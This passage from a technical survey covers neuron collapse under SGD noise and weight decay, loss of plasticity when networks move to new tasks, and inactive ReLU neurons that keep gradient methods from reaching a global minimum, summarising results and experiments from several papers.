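Weight decay is another possible explanation, because it shrinks any difference between two neurons that the loss does not maintain. With a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005 shrinks such a difference by a factor of e every 2,000 steps, or e⁵⁰ over 100,000 steps. It acts faster at higher learning rates and does not depend directly on batch size, so it would explain the learning-rate results without predicting a consistent batch-size effect. The label-noise results are better evidence that noise matters, although wrong labels also weaken the average signal that would keep neurons apart.

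Ramachandran and Sra measured the two forces separately in a small Transformer trained on addition modulo 17 with AdamW, an adaptive optimiser with weight decay. For pairs of neurons in its feed-forward layer, the average gradient alone pushed the weights apart at 89–95% of checkpoints, while weight decay pulled them together. The noise terms were more than a hundred times smaller than the drift.

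This network had only 202 training examples and used batches of 128, so its minibatch noise was unusually weak. The measurement shows that weight decay can draw neurons together with almost no help from noise, but not whether weight decay or noise dominated in the image classifiers. Separating the two effects there would require runs without weight decay at several batch sizes.

### A worse fit that generalises better

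Chen and colleagues regard collapse as beneficial because it limits overfitting. They explain this with a linear model in which a two-layer "student" network learns from the noisy outputs of a simpler "teacher" network.

A linear map splits into independent modes, each with a strength called its singular value. The teacher has only a few modes, but the noise adds many weak ones to the data. The student represents each mode as the product of two weights, one in each layer. If both weights equal w, the loss for a mode of strength s is ¼(w² − s)². The point w = 0, where the student leaves out the mode, is an invariant set.

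Without gradient noise, the student eventually learns every mode, the strongest first. Test error falls while it learns the teacher's modes and rises when it starts to fit the noise in the data, so the only remedy is to stop early. If the gradient noise has amplitude ζ, the attraction condition becomes s < ηζ²/2, and the student never learns modes below this threshold. Modes above it end up weaker than in the data, by ηζ²/2 on average. In this model, gradient noise therefore has the same average effect as weight decay, an explicit penalty on the squared weights.

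In simulations, Chen and colleagues used a teacher with eight modes and a student with 64 inputs and outputs. They trained at a high learning rate for 50,000 steps, then cut the rate tenfold. Runs with more label noise had lower test loss, as did runs that used smaller batches instead of label noise. Cutting the learning rate lowers the threshold, so some collapsed modes become learnable again. The modes that have sunk closest to zero take the longest to return, and most of these are weak modes that come from noise in the data.

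Chen and colleagues tested this explanation on the two image classifiers. They trained both at a learning rate of 0.1 and cut it to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps, averaging over eight runs. Training loss and test accuracy had already levelled off by step 10,000, yet the number of independent neurons kept falling. The later they cut the learning rate, the higher the test accuracy afterwards. Ganguli described this as a correlation that the linear model might explain. Weight decay also had more time to act in the longer runs, so the experiment does not show that noise caused the improvement.

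The collapsed solution is still suboptimal for the training loss. In the linear model, every critical point that is not a global minimum is a saddle, and a student that ignores some of the data's modes is at one. Gradient descent on the full data would leave this saddle and reach a lower training loss, but here noise prevents the escape. Ganguli says the same of identical neurons in general, because they can always lower the loss by specialising. That is too broad for nonlinear networks, since Petzka and Sminchisescu construct minima with identical neurons where no small change lowers the loss.

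The benefit of collapse also depends on the data, because the threshold removes weak modes whether they come from noise or from the teacher. If the teacher had many weak but real modes, the student would lose them too. Lower test loss is a reason to welcome collapse, but it is not evidence that SGD reaches lower training loss.

### Merging in cascades

Ramachandran and Sra, in their September 2026 paper on percolation, studied the order in which neurons merge. They link two neurons or subnetworks when their weights come close enough, and track the share of the network in the largest linked cluster. To detect merges, they divide the variance of this share across training runs by its squared mean. If the largest cluster has doubled in a fraction w of the runs and not in the rest, this ratio is w(1−w)/(1+w)², which peaks at 1/8 when w is one third.

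If clusters merge pairwise at a constant rate, the typical cluster size grows in proportion to time. Each doubling then takes about twice as long as the one before, so each variance peak occurs at roughly twice the time of the previous one.

Ramachandran and Sra argue that large merges require nested symmetry, in which whole subnetworks, not just single neurons, can swap places. They trained a binary tree of 32 GELU neurons and a flat layer of 32 GELU neurons to reproduce a single GELU function. In 32 runs of 6,000 steps, the tree reached a single cluster 47% of the time, while the flat layer never did and ended with about 2.3 clusters on average. Only the tree merged two 16-neuron halves in one step, but most merges, even in the tree, added one neuron at a time.

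The first variance peak in the tree had the predicted height of 1/8, but the later merges came at nearly even intervals instead of intervals that doubled each time. Ramachandran and Sra attribute this to weight decay, which shrinks the remaining differences at a steady exponential rate.

The strength of the evidence for cascades in trained networks varies. For these networks, Ramachandran and Sra track the effective rank of a weight matrix (roughly how many independent directions it uses) instead of counting clusters, and compare the timing of the peaks with randomised signals that have the same frequency spectrum. In the Transformer, peaks came at epochs 4,500, 9,500 and 20,000, and at most 0.1% of the randomised signals fitted the pattern as well as the real signal did. The figure was 4.9% for a heart disease data set, 10.7% for FashionMNIST (images of clothing) and 80.2% for a credit data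 set, where the apparent cascade is indistinguishable from noise.

In another experiment relevant to escape, they trained six neurons with label noise at a learning rate of 0.2 until most had merged into about two clusters. At step 3,000, they added a fast-varying component to the target, lowered the noise by cutting the learning rate and the label noise twentyfold each, made both changes, or changed nothing. The table gives the share of 40 runs in each case whose clusters had begun to split within the next 2,000 steps.

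| Change at step 3,000 | Runs that split |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Lower noise | 10% |
| New target and lower noise | 12% |
| New target | 30% |

Separating the neurons would reduce the loss on the new target, but in most runs they stayed together. Lowering the learning rate reduces the noise and so weakens the attraction, but it also slows escape proportionally. Over a fixed number of steps, this slowdown can outweigh the benefit of weaker attraction.

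### Loss of trainability

Collapse that helps on one data set may do harm if the network later has to learn something new. Loss of trainability means that a network stops making progress as its tasks change. Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025), in *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, link it to gradient noise and unstable curvature. They first show that none of six common warning signs, including low curvature rank, large weights and small gradients, reliably predicts it.

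Their noise criterion concerns the largest step that still lowers the loss on average. If the loss has curvature at most C, the gradient has length |g| and single-example gradients have variance σ², a sufficient condition is

α < (2/C) · |g|² / (|g|² + σ²/β),

where α is the step size. The right-hand side is at most 2β|g|²/(Cσ²). Steps above this limit are dominated by noise.

The same limit appears in the theory of stochastic collapse. Near an invariant set, g and σ both shrink in proportion to the distance from the set, so their ratio stays constant. In one direction with downward curvature −c, where curvature has standard deviation s across examples, setting C = c makes the limit 2βc/s². Under Chen and colleagues' condition, this is exactly the learning rate above which the set attracts. The limit is about 0.07 in the example with c = 0.01, s = 3 and batches of 32.

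Baveja and colleagues' second criterion limits the step when the measured curvature fluctuates strongly between updates. They combined the two criteria into a rule that adjusts each layer's step size, and tested it on 40 successive tasks. In each task, a network with 256 neurons per hidden layer had to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits. With the optimiser Adam and weight decay, accuracy fell to chance over the sequence as the effective step size gradually increased. With the rule, which cut the steps sharply, accuracy kept improving.

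This supports the view that too much noise can stop learning, but it does not show that duplicate or vanished neurons were responsible, because Baveja and colleagues did not count them. In one of their comparisons, a network with weight decay lost nearly all its accuracy while the rank of its curvature matrix stayed high. That failure may have had a different cause, because a network that had collapsed to a few independent neurons would probably have a low-rank curvature matrix.

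## Two ReLU neurons moved to a new task

A network that has learned one task often learns the next one more slowly than a freshly initialised network. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Duplicate neurons are a plausible cause, because training has to separate them before the network can use them for something new. In *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues study this in a network with two ReLU neurons. They train it first on a task that aligns the neurons, then on one it can fit well only if they separate.

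Training on the second task starts from the weights learned on the first. The argument that a random initialisation almost never produces near-duplicate neurons does not apply here, because earlier training has already brought the neurons together.

### The two tasks

The inputs x are spread uniformly over a disk of radius 2. The network has no biases and computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x), with σ(z) = max(z, 0).

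Each neuron is active on the half of the disk that its incoming weights point towards. In the first task, the source, the label is σ(x₁), where x₁ is the first coordinate of the input. In the second task, the target, the label is ‖x‖, the distance from the centre. Training minimises the risk (half the mean squared error) plus a weight-decay penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖². Source training lasts time T, with learning rate η and a batch of b new inputs per update.

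A single ReLU neuron can fit the source, so both neurons turn towards the first axis. Once aligned, they act as one neuron with output ωσ(u·x), where u is the shared direction and ω the combined strength. On the target, this output has risk

1 − (2/π)ω + ω²/4,

which is never below 1 − 4/π² ≈ 0.595. Two neurons that point in opposite directions compute ω|u·x| instead, and target training brings their risk to 1 − 8/π² + 2λ². This is 0.194 at λ = 1/20, the main value in the simulations, and stays below 0.27 for every λ up to 1/5, the range that the theorem covers. Zhao and colleagues count a run as recovered once its risk falls to 0.4, which is possible only if the neurons separate.

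The best aligned pairs are saddles of the target's average loss, because the loss falls as soon as the neurons start to separate. This should be a favourable case for escape.

### Gradient flow recovers and SGD does not

Let δ be the angle between w₁ and w₂. Under gradient flow, δ shrinks like e^(−λT) during long source training. On the target it grows like e^((2/π−λ)t), so the time needed to undo the shrinkage is about

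λT/(2/π − λ),

plus a constant. At λ = 1/20 this is 0.085T, so 400 units of source training cost about 34 units of delay. The network loses some plasticity, but it always recovers.

Alignment is also harmless under gradient flow when there is only one task. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, train two ReLU neurons to imitate two target neurons whose directions differ by at most 90°. When the initial weights are small, both neurons first turn towards the direction midway between the two targets, approach a saddle there, and then split. Gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every start, and the delay grows only logarithmically as the initial scale shrinks. With 100 input dimensions, initial weights of length 0.001 and target directions at a right angle, a rough estimate from their formula puts the neurons about 0.01 radians apart near the saddle.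 Long source training with weight decay can bring them a million times closer.

Zhao and colleagues' theorem for SGD compares two runs from the same random start. The fresh run trains on the target straight away, and the warm run trains on the source first. For any small ε, with probability at least

1 − ε − C(b/η)e^(−γT) − C(1 + (T+H)/η)e^(−c/η),

the fresh run recovers within a fixed time and the warm run has still not recovered at target time H. Here C and c are positive constants and γ is a rate between λ/2 and λ. The term with e^(−γT) becomes negligible once T is comfortably above log(b/η)/γ. The last term stays negligible as long as T and H are much shorter than e^(c/η). After source training of order log(b/η), SGD therefore fails with high probability for a time that is exponential in 1/η. The proof leaves some constants without explicit values, so it gives no numerical threshold for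 η.

### The inputs that separate the neurons

Suppose both neurons are active on an input and have the same outgoing weight a. The error e on that input then changes both w₁ and w₂ by −ηeax/b. This change cancels in w₁ − w₂, so only weight decay affects the difference, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ. If neither neuron is active, only weight decay acts. With unequal outgoing weights, the same random matrix still multiplies both neurons' weights, and Zhao and colleagues prove that the separation shrinks on average. Every update contains minibatch noise, but on these inputs it moves the two neurons together.

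Two neurons at angle δ move independently only on inputs that activate exactly one of them. These inputs form two thin wedges of the disk, each of angle δ, so a random input falls there with probability 2δ/2π = δ/π. The average gradient separates the neurons only through these wedges, which make the separation grow at rate 2/π − λ instead of shrinking at rate λ.

As δ shrinks, the average push shrinks in proportion because disagreeing inputs become rarer, but each one still changes the separation by an amount of order η/b. Gradient flow applies the average push continuously, while SGD changes the separation only when it draws a disagreeing input. The same gap between average and typical behaviour appeared in the one-parameter model where SGD settles on a maximum. In the smooth two-neuron network, by contrast, almost every input distinguishes the neurons slightly.

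The expected number of disagreeing inputs is easy to calculate. SGD draws b/η inputs per unit of time. Until the first disagreement, the angle falls like δe^(−λt), so the total over an endless run is

∫ (b/η)(δ/π)e^(−λt) dt = bδ/(πλη).

Zhao and colleagues call Γ = bδ/η the disagreement budget. At λ = 1/20, the expected number of disagreements is about 6.4Γ. Because this total is finite, a run that draws no disagreeing input early will probably never draw one.

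One of their runs has T = 400, η = 0.001, b = 16 and λ = 1/20. If an angle of one radian shrinks by a factor of e^20 during source training, it ends at 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the expected number of inputs on which the neurons disagree is about 0.0002. The actual angle at the task switch was larger, 1.67 × 10⁻⁸, because the steady shrinkage does not begin at once, and this raises the expected number to 0.0017. At the switch, the neurons disagreed on about one input in 190 million, and that fraction was falling by a factor of e every 20 time units. Gradient descent from this checkpoint reached a risk of 0.4 at t ≈ 34. Four SGD runs from the same checkpoint drew no input on which the neurons disagreed and stayed at about 0.6.

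A longer run would not have helped. The batch size would have to be about 9,400 for the expected number of disagreements from this checkpoint to reach one. More generally, Zhao and colleagues prove that recovery with a fixed probability within N updates requires, up to constants, Nb ≥ e^(λT) target inputs in total and a batch size b ≥ ηe^(λT), unless N is exponentially large in 1/η. Increasing N at fixed b and η cannot satisfy the batch-size condition.

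Baveja and colleagues likewise recommend smaller steps or, equivalently, larger batches to counter loss of trainability. This helps only weakly in the two-neuron model, where doubling b/η at λ = 1/20 offsets just 14 more units of source training.

The earlier criteria for whether noise attracts SGD miss this effect because they use only the curvature and the noise at the aligned pair, and neither depends on how long source training lasted. At the aligned pair, the average of the individual losses' second derivatives gives contraction, while the second derivative of the average loss gives escape. The two would agree for smooth losses, but they differ here because the boundary between active and inactive inputs moves as the neurons separate. The outcome depends on how the angle compares with η/b when the task changes.

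### Limits of the theorem

For any fixed T, SGD with a small enough learning rate η follows gradient flow and recovers in bounded time, and its probability of failure shrinks exponentially in 1/η. Failure requires T to grow as η shrinks, but only as fast as log(1/η).

The theorem also applies only when both outgoing weights are positive, the two neurons lie on opposite sides of the source direction, and their combined strength is below 3/4. A standard Gaussian initialisation meets these conditions with a probability of just over 1%. This probability does not measure how often SGD fails overall, because the theorem does not cover other initialisations.

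Weight decay is essential to the result. Without it, the angle shrinks only like 1/T during source training, and the chance of drawing a disagreeing input on the target falls more slowly. Zhao and colleagues tested this in simulations with b = 16, η = 0.01 and an initial angle of 10⁻⁵. With weight decay in the target phase, 4% of runs recovered at λ = 0.05 and 29% at λ = 0.01, and both shares levelled off long before the runs ended at t = 1,000. Without weight decay, the share kept rising and reached 98%.

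Finally, the network has two neurons and no biases. The probability δ/π holds in any input dimension if the input distribution is the same in every direction. In a wider network, however, other neurons may fit the target while the aligned pair stays together. For smooth activations the wedge has no sharp edge, and it is an open question how often SGD draws useful inputs there.

### Recovery follows the budget

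In their main simulation, Zhao and colleagues drew 64 initialisations covered by the theorem and used η = 0.001, b = 16 and λ = 1/20. They saved checkpoints at several points in source training and trained from each on the target for 200 time units, once with SGD and once with gradient descent. Gradient descent recovered from every checkpoint. SGD recovered from all 64 checkpoints saved at T = 100, 59 at T = 200, 20 at T = 300 and 7 at T = 400. The counts were almost the same when the source training used gradient descent, so noise during that phase did not cause the failures.

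The seven recoveries at T = 400 came from runs that started with the two neurons pointing in nearly opposite directions. Source training shrank one neuron almost to zero before it could turn, so the angle between them stayed large. The network could still learn the new task in these runs because the nearly vanished neuron had not aligned with the other.

Zhao and colleagues built checkpoints with chosen angles to test the budget directly. If every disagreeing input led to recovery, the recovered share would be about 1 − e^(−Γ/(πλ)). The table compares this prediction with 128 runs per setting, all at η = 0.01 and λ = 0.05. Its last column gives the share that would have recovered by t = 200 if the angle had not shrunk.

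| Batch size | Angle at the switch | Budget Γ | Runs recovered | Predicted | Predicted with a fixed angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.016 | 7.8% | 9.7% | 63.9% |
| 64 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.064 | 25.0% | 33.5% | 98.3% |
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 0.10 | 33.6% | 47.1% | 99.8% |
| 16 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.16 | 63.3% | 63.9% | 100% |
| 64 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.64 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 100% |

The runs continued to t = 450, but none recovered after t ≈ 112. The prediction is slightly too high in most settings because a disagreeing input does not always lead to recovery. In a larger set of these constructed checkpoints, 81% to 100% of the runs that drew at least one such input recovered, depending on the setting. One such input is usually enough because it raises the angle to about η/b and so the budget to about 1, which makes several more disagreements likely.

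The learning rate had a weak effect, as the theory predicts. With batches of 16 and η = 0.004, half of the runs failed after a source time of about 242. A learning rate 16 times smaller raised this to 295, an increase of 53 time units. The logarithmic formula predicts an increase of 55.

### Noise that moves the neurons separately

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues tests the claim that noise lets SGD escape. After every update, they added a small random vector of scale s√η to each neuron's weights, using either independent vectors for the two neurons or the same vector for both. Without added noise, 4% of runs recovered by t = 1,000. Independent noise with s = 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ raised this to 23%, 89% and 100%. Shared noise of the same sizes gave 4%, 5% and 10%.

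Independent noise keeps the angle between the neurons from shrinking below a certain size, so inputs on which the neurons disagree keep arriving at a steady rate. Minibatch noise resembles shared noise on all other inputs. The effect of noise therefore depends on whether it acts on the difference between the neurons, and a tiny amount that does is enough.

### Cloned neurons and loss of plasticity in larger networks

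In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that standard methods gradually lose plasticity over long sequences of tasks, until a deep network learns no better than a shallow one. They showed this with ImageNet images and in reinforcement learning.

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, explain the loss of plasticity by invariant sets that trap training. In some of these sets, neurons are frozen, with an activation that is flat on every input they receive. In others, neurons are clones of each other, though their weights need not be identical. Suppose the neurons in each layer form groups, and all the neurons in a group have the same total incoming weight from each group below and the same total outgoing weight to each group above. Then all the neurons in a group have the same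 output and receive the same error signal, whatever the data. SGD, momentum and Adam preserve these equal totals, so a new task does not break up the groups.

Joudaki and colleagues suggest that weight decay may be an exception. But uniform weight decay multiplies every weight by the same factor, so equal totals stay equal. In Zhao and colleagues' model, it even draws neurons together.

Joudaki and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, doubled their width by cloning every neuron, and trained them for another 500 epochs. The clones did not separate under SGD or Adam. In fully connected networks, adding Gaussian noise to the gradients began to separate them, even when the noise lasted one step and was only 1% of the gradient's size. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also separated them. Vision transformers left the cloned set after a small perturbation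 but stayed close to it, so breaking the symmetry does not guarantee that a network regains its full range of solutions.

Clones also form without being introduced deliberately. Joudaki and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 40 image classification tasks in a row, and depending on the architecture, the share of dead or duplicate neurons rose as training accuracy fell. This is a correlation, and either change could have caused the other. An intervention on a regression task with a drifting target gives stronger evidence. Under SGD, the loss rose as duplicate features accumulated. Halfway through, Joudaki and colleagues switched to continual backpropagation, a method from Dohare and colleagues' group that regularly reinitialises the least useful neurons, and both the loss and the number of duplicates fell. Dropout, which had separated the artificial clones, gave mixed results on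 this task.

Training for a finite time normally leaves neurons slightly different instead of identical. In Zhao and colleagues' model, their budget determines whether this small difference is still large enough for SGD to use.

Common warning signs can miss such a failure. In the two-neuron model, each neuron remains active on half of the inputs, so counting inactive neurons doesn't reveal the problem. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that measures of rank can fail too. In their regression example, only two of the n inputs have nonzero labels. The hidden neurons give n − 2 independent responses, close to the maximum of n, but all of them output zero on those two inputs. The output weights are also zero, so every example's gradient is zero and no batch can move the network. With random hidden weights instead, one full-gradient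 step removes nearly all of the loss if the network is wide enough.

Their classification example is less severe. The full gradient is zero because the training examples' contributions cancel, so minibatch noise might still move the network.

Larger models also lose plasticity, but later than smaller ones. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn and measured at intervals how quickly a copy of each model learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually became slower at this. The number of tasks before the decline began grew roughly as the 0.83 power of model size, so doubling the size multiplied that number by about 1.8.

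Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smaller models on a fixed mixture of all eight languages. These models declined too, so the decline does not require abrupt changes of task, though gradual changes make it milder, according to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026). Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single cause. Weight size, inactive neurons and unusual attention patterns each matched the decline in some models but not in others. They did not measure duplicate neurons, so it is unknown whether near-duplicates contribute to the decline in language models.

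Low loss on the old task does not reliably predict how well pretrained weights will work as an initialisation for a new one. *Local Redundancy* (2026) compares ways of choosing a checkpoint for transfer between time-series tasks. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss adapted less well than one chosen by a measure based on how far the loss drops when the network fits random labels.

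## ReLU neurons that are inactive from the start

In Zhao and colleagues' model, the two aligned neurons could separate only on the rare inputs that activated exactly one of them. An inactive ReLU neuron outputs zero on every training input, so none of those inputs gives it a gradient. Random initialisation can produce such neurons, and those in the first hidden layer stay inactive throughout training.

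### No gradient from any example

A neuron in the first hidden layer with incoming weights w and bias b outputs max(w·x + b, 0) for an input x, and the next layer multiplies this output by the neuron's outgoing weights v. Suppose w·x + b is negative on every training input. The gradient with respect to v is then zero because it has the neuron's output as a factor, and the gradient with respect to w and b is zero because it has the slope of the ReLU as a factor. This is true for each example, so the neuron's gradient is zero on every minibatch and has no minibatch noise.

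A larger learning rate does not help, because the neuron's gradient is zero. Adam, momentum and similar methods compute each parameter's step from its gradients so far, so if these were all zero, the step is zero too. Changes elsewhere in the network make no difference to a first-layer neuron, because it receives the raw inputs, which training does not alter. Only new inputs, from data augmentation or a new task, could activate it.

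Weight decay changes an inactive neuron's parameters, but it multiplies w and b by the same factor at each update, so w·x + b shrinks towards zero without changing sign. Many training recipes exempt biases from weight decay. In that case w·x + b drifts towards b, so the neuron stays inactive if b is negative. It can become active if b is positive, but a neuron with a positive bias is inactive only if all the training inputs lie well away from the origin.

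The parameter settings at which a given first-layer neuron is inactive form an invariant set of SGD. Unlike the invariant sets that come from mirror symmetry, this one is defined by strict inequalities rather than equations, so it has positive volume and a random initialisation can land inside it.

There is usually still a path out along which the loss never rises, as in a non-attracting region. While the neuron is inactive, setting v to zero does not change the loss. With v at zero, moving w and b until the neuron switches on does not change it either. A small change in v then lowers the loss if the remaining errors correlate with the neuron's output. However, SGD cannot take even the first step along this path. This does not contradict Petzka and Sminchisescu's theorems, which they proved for sigmoid-type activations, but it is a counterexample to the informal argument that noise will find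 such a path given enough time.

Minibatch noise can make an active neuron inactive but cannot reactivate it, so under plain SGD the number of inactive neurons in the first layer never falls. With momentum, a neuron that becomes inactive during training may keep moving for a while and could become active again, but one that was inactive from the start has no momentum to move it.

A neuron that is off on only some of the examples can also get stuck. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) proves this for a single ReLU neuron without a bias and two examples with positive labels. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1), both labels are 1, and w·x starts at −0.1 on the first input and 0.1 on the second. Only the second example has a nonzero gradient. Fitting it moves w along the second input, which takes w·x on the first input from −0.1 to −0.46.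 Training ends with the second example fitted and the neuron still off on the first, although w = (1, 1.5) fits both. Both gradients are then zero, so the noise at this suboptimal minimum is zero as well.

### When deeper neurons revive

The inputs to a neuron in a later layer change as training updates the earlier weights. Suppose a neuron receives activations z₁ and z₂ with weights 1 and −2 and has zero bias. It is inactive as long as z₁ is below 2z₂ on every example. Gradients passing through other neurons in its layer can still update the first layer, which may raise z₁ enough to activate the neuron.

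Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, call such a neuron "tentatively dead". A neuron is "permanently dead" if no change in the layer below can activate it, for example when its weights and bias are all negative, because ReLU activations are never negative. If its n incoming weights and its bias are drawn independently from distributions symmetric about zero, the probability that all of them are negative is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, or about 1 in 2,000 for n = 10.

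Revival also requires at least one active neuron in every hidden layer. If a whole layer is inactive, no gradient passes through it, so the layers below stop learning and cannot reactivate it.

Accounts of neurons recovering sometimes use a weaker definition of inactivity. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes inactive ReLU neurons as common during training but says they rarely stay inactive throughout. In its toy example, the neuron is inactive on one training example and active on the next, which is ordinary behaviour for a ReLU.

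### The probability of an inactive start

Suppose a network has one input, the training inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1, and each neuron's weight w and bias b are independent standard normal numbers. A neuron is inactive if wx + b is negative on the whole interval. Since wx + b is a straight line in x, this happens exactly when it is negative at both ends, that is, when b < 0 and w + b < 0. The points (w, b) that satisfy both conditions form a 135-degree wedge. The distribution of (w, b) is the same in every direction, so a neuron is inactive with probability 135/360 = 3/8.

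In a layer of four such neurons, at least one is inactive with probability 1 − (5/8)⁴ ≈ 0.85. All four are inactive with probability (3/8)⁴ ≈ 0.02, and if this is the only hidden layer, the network can then learn only a constant output.

The probability that a ReLU neuron is inactive from the start depends on the range of the inputs. Shin and Karniadakis derived a formula for inputs that fill a ball around the origin. The probability is higher for smaller balls, because the bias then outweighs the weighted inputs more often. For a single input, it is 1/4 if the input lies between −1 and 1, and 1/3 if it lies between −0.577 and 0.577. In the second case, they suggest starting with 300 neurons if the task needs 200.

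Setting the biases to zero can make inactive neurons less or more likely, depending on the inputs. If the inputs average to zero, so does w·x, so it cannot be negative on all of them and no first-layer neuron is inactive. If the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, however, any negative weight makes the neuron inactive, and setting the bias to zero raises the probability of this from 3/8 to 1/2. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) points out that, with zero biases, the inputs for which a neuron or layer outputs zero form a convex cone with its tip at the origin. Centring the data prevents all of it from falling inside the cone.

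The probability that a neuron starts out inactive also depends on the number of inputs. If the inputs fill the box [0, 1]ᵈ, the neuron is inactive on all of them only when its bias is negative and larger in magnitude than the sum of its positive weights. With two inputs, this happens with a probability of about 0.28. With 100 inputs, the positive weights add up to about 40 on average, so a standard normal bias is almost never negative enough. Real data usually fill only a small part of the box, so a neuron can be inactive on every training example without being inactive on the whole box.

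### A theorem on missing the global minimum

Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, used inactive neurons to prove that SGD and Adam usually fail to reach a global minimum. They consider a sequence of fully connected ReLU networks with one output, in which the number of parameters grows without limit while the number of inputs stays fixed. The loss is the mean squared error on the training data. Their main assumptions are:

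- The inputs lie in a fixed box, and no two training inputs are the same.
- The initial parameters are independent and normal, up to scale factors. Other distributions also work if their density is positive around zero. The first layer's weights must not become arbitrarily large compared with its biases, which rules out zero biases.
- The first layer's width limits the widths of the later layers, although the limit may grow as fast as one likes.
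- With probability tending to one, no parameter setting achieves zero loss.

Under these assumptions, the probability tends to one that the lowest loss over the whole run is strictly above the lowest loss the network could achieve. The theorem holds for any learning rates and batch sizes. It covers plain SGD, momentum, RMSprop, Adam and several other methods, all of which leave a parameter unchanged if its gradient has always been zero.

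Let n be the width of the first hidden layer, m the largest width, H the number of hidden layers, and q the probability that an initial parameter is negative. If zero loss is impossible, the probability that a run gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss is at most

min{ Ce^(−cn), [1 − q^(m(m+1))]^(H−1) },

where C and c are positive constants. The first bound shrinks exponentially with width and the second with depth. The second is very weak in all but the narrowest networks. With q = ½, it falls to one half at about 45 hidden layers for width 2, but only at about 10³³ layers for width 10.

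The proof for wide networks has four steps:

1. Each first-layer neuron has at least some fixed probability of being inactive, independently of the others. The probability that fewer than three are inactive therefore falls exponentially with the width. With a probability of 3/8 per neuron, a layer of 20 has at least three inactive neurons 99.3% of the time.
2. These neurons receive zero gradient from every batch, so they stay inactive.
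3. If three neurons were free to move, they could change the network's response to a single training input. Choose a direction along which no other training input has the same position as this one, and let t be the position relative to it. Let ε be smaller than the distance to any other training input along this direction. With σ for the ReLU, the function (δ/ε)[2σ(t + ε/2) + 10σ(t − ε) − 12σ(t − 3ε/4)] equals δ at the chosen input and zero at all the others.
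4. The best network with three inactive neurons is therefore strictly worse than the best network overall.

In a network with one hidden layer, the fourth step is immediate because adding the bump corrects one prediction without changing the others. In deeper networks, later layers would distort the bump, so Do and colleagues instead show that the three neurons can move one prediction to any value between two predictions the network already makes. They treat constant predictions separately.

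For networks that grow deeper but not wider, the proof uses a hidden layer, other than the first, whose weights and biases all start negative. This layer outputs zero on every input and its parameters never change, so the network can only predict a constant, which is not the best fit.

Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025), in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, extended the result to the true risk, which is the expected loss on new data. The activation can be any non-constant function with a flat piece, including ReLU and its powers. For every fully connected network with at least one hidden layer, the probability of missing the optimal risk is above zero, provided that the average label varies with the input. Do, Jentzen and Riekert call this a weak conclusion because it gives no size for the probability. They also show that the probability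 tends to one for sufficiently deep networks. For a network of fixed size, the probability can be tiny. In the 3/8 example, 20 first-layer neurons are all inactive with a probability of about three in a billion.

### What an inactive neuron costs

A run that misses the global minimum can still reach a low loss. The theorem gives no lower limit on the gap between the final loss and the global minimum, and Do and colleagues emphasise that SGD may come close to the best loss. If 375 of 1,000 first-layer neurons are inactive, the run can do no better than the best network with 625 neurons in that layer, but that network may fit almost as well. With the same fraction inactive, starting with 1,600 neurons would leave about 1,000 active. The theorem would still apply to this larger network, even if its loss were as low as the 1,000-neuron network's global minimum.

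The theorem assumes that zero loss is impossible, which excludes many of the overparameterised networks that practitioners train. Shin and Karniadakis prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer of width m can fit any m + 1 non-degenerate training examples. The theorem therefore does not cover networks this wide relative to their training set, although they also start with inactive neurons.

*Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) gives a positive result for networks with one hidden layer and nearly orthogonal inputs. The loss keeps falling as long as each example activates at least one neuron. If, at initialisation, an example activates a neuron whose outgoing weight has the right sign, at least one neuron stays active on it throughout training. A random neuron meets both conditions for a given example with probability 1/4, so with p neurons, all n examples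 have such a neuron with probability at least 1 − n(3/4)^p. A width of 4 log(n/ε) is therefore enough to succeed with probability 1 − ε. For 1,000 examples and a 1% risk of failure, that is about 46 neurons.

Inactive neurons can prevent a network from fitting its target when it has no spare neurons. The function |x| needs exactly two ReLU neurons. Shin and Karniadakis trained networks of width 2 on ten samples of this function between −1 and 1. At least one of the two neurons is inactive with probability 1 − (3/4)² ≈ 0.44, and only one of their five runs reached zero error. All five runs with width 10 reached zero error, as expected, since the probability of having fewer than two active neurons is then about 0.003%.

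Depth makes the problem worse in narrow networks. Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, call a network "born dead" if its output is constant at the start. This happens when some hidden layer is inactive on all the data. For a fixed input, symmetric random weights leave each neuron off with probability ½, so a layer of width N is entirely off with probability 1/2ᴺ. Summing over L layers bounds the probability that the network is born dead by L/2ᴺ, so a width of log₂(L/δ) keeps it at or below δ. A network with ten layers of width 10 is born dead less than 1% of the time, compared with about 60% at width 3. At any fixed width, the probability tends to one as depth grows.

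A ReLU network is born dead if its output is the same for every input at initialisation. Any gradient-based method then trains it to output the best constant, which for squared error is the mean of the labels.

### Remedies at initialisation

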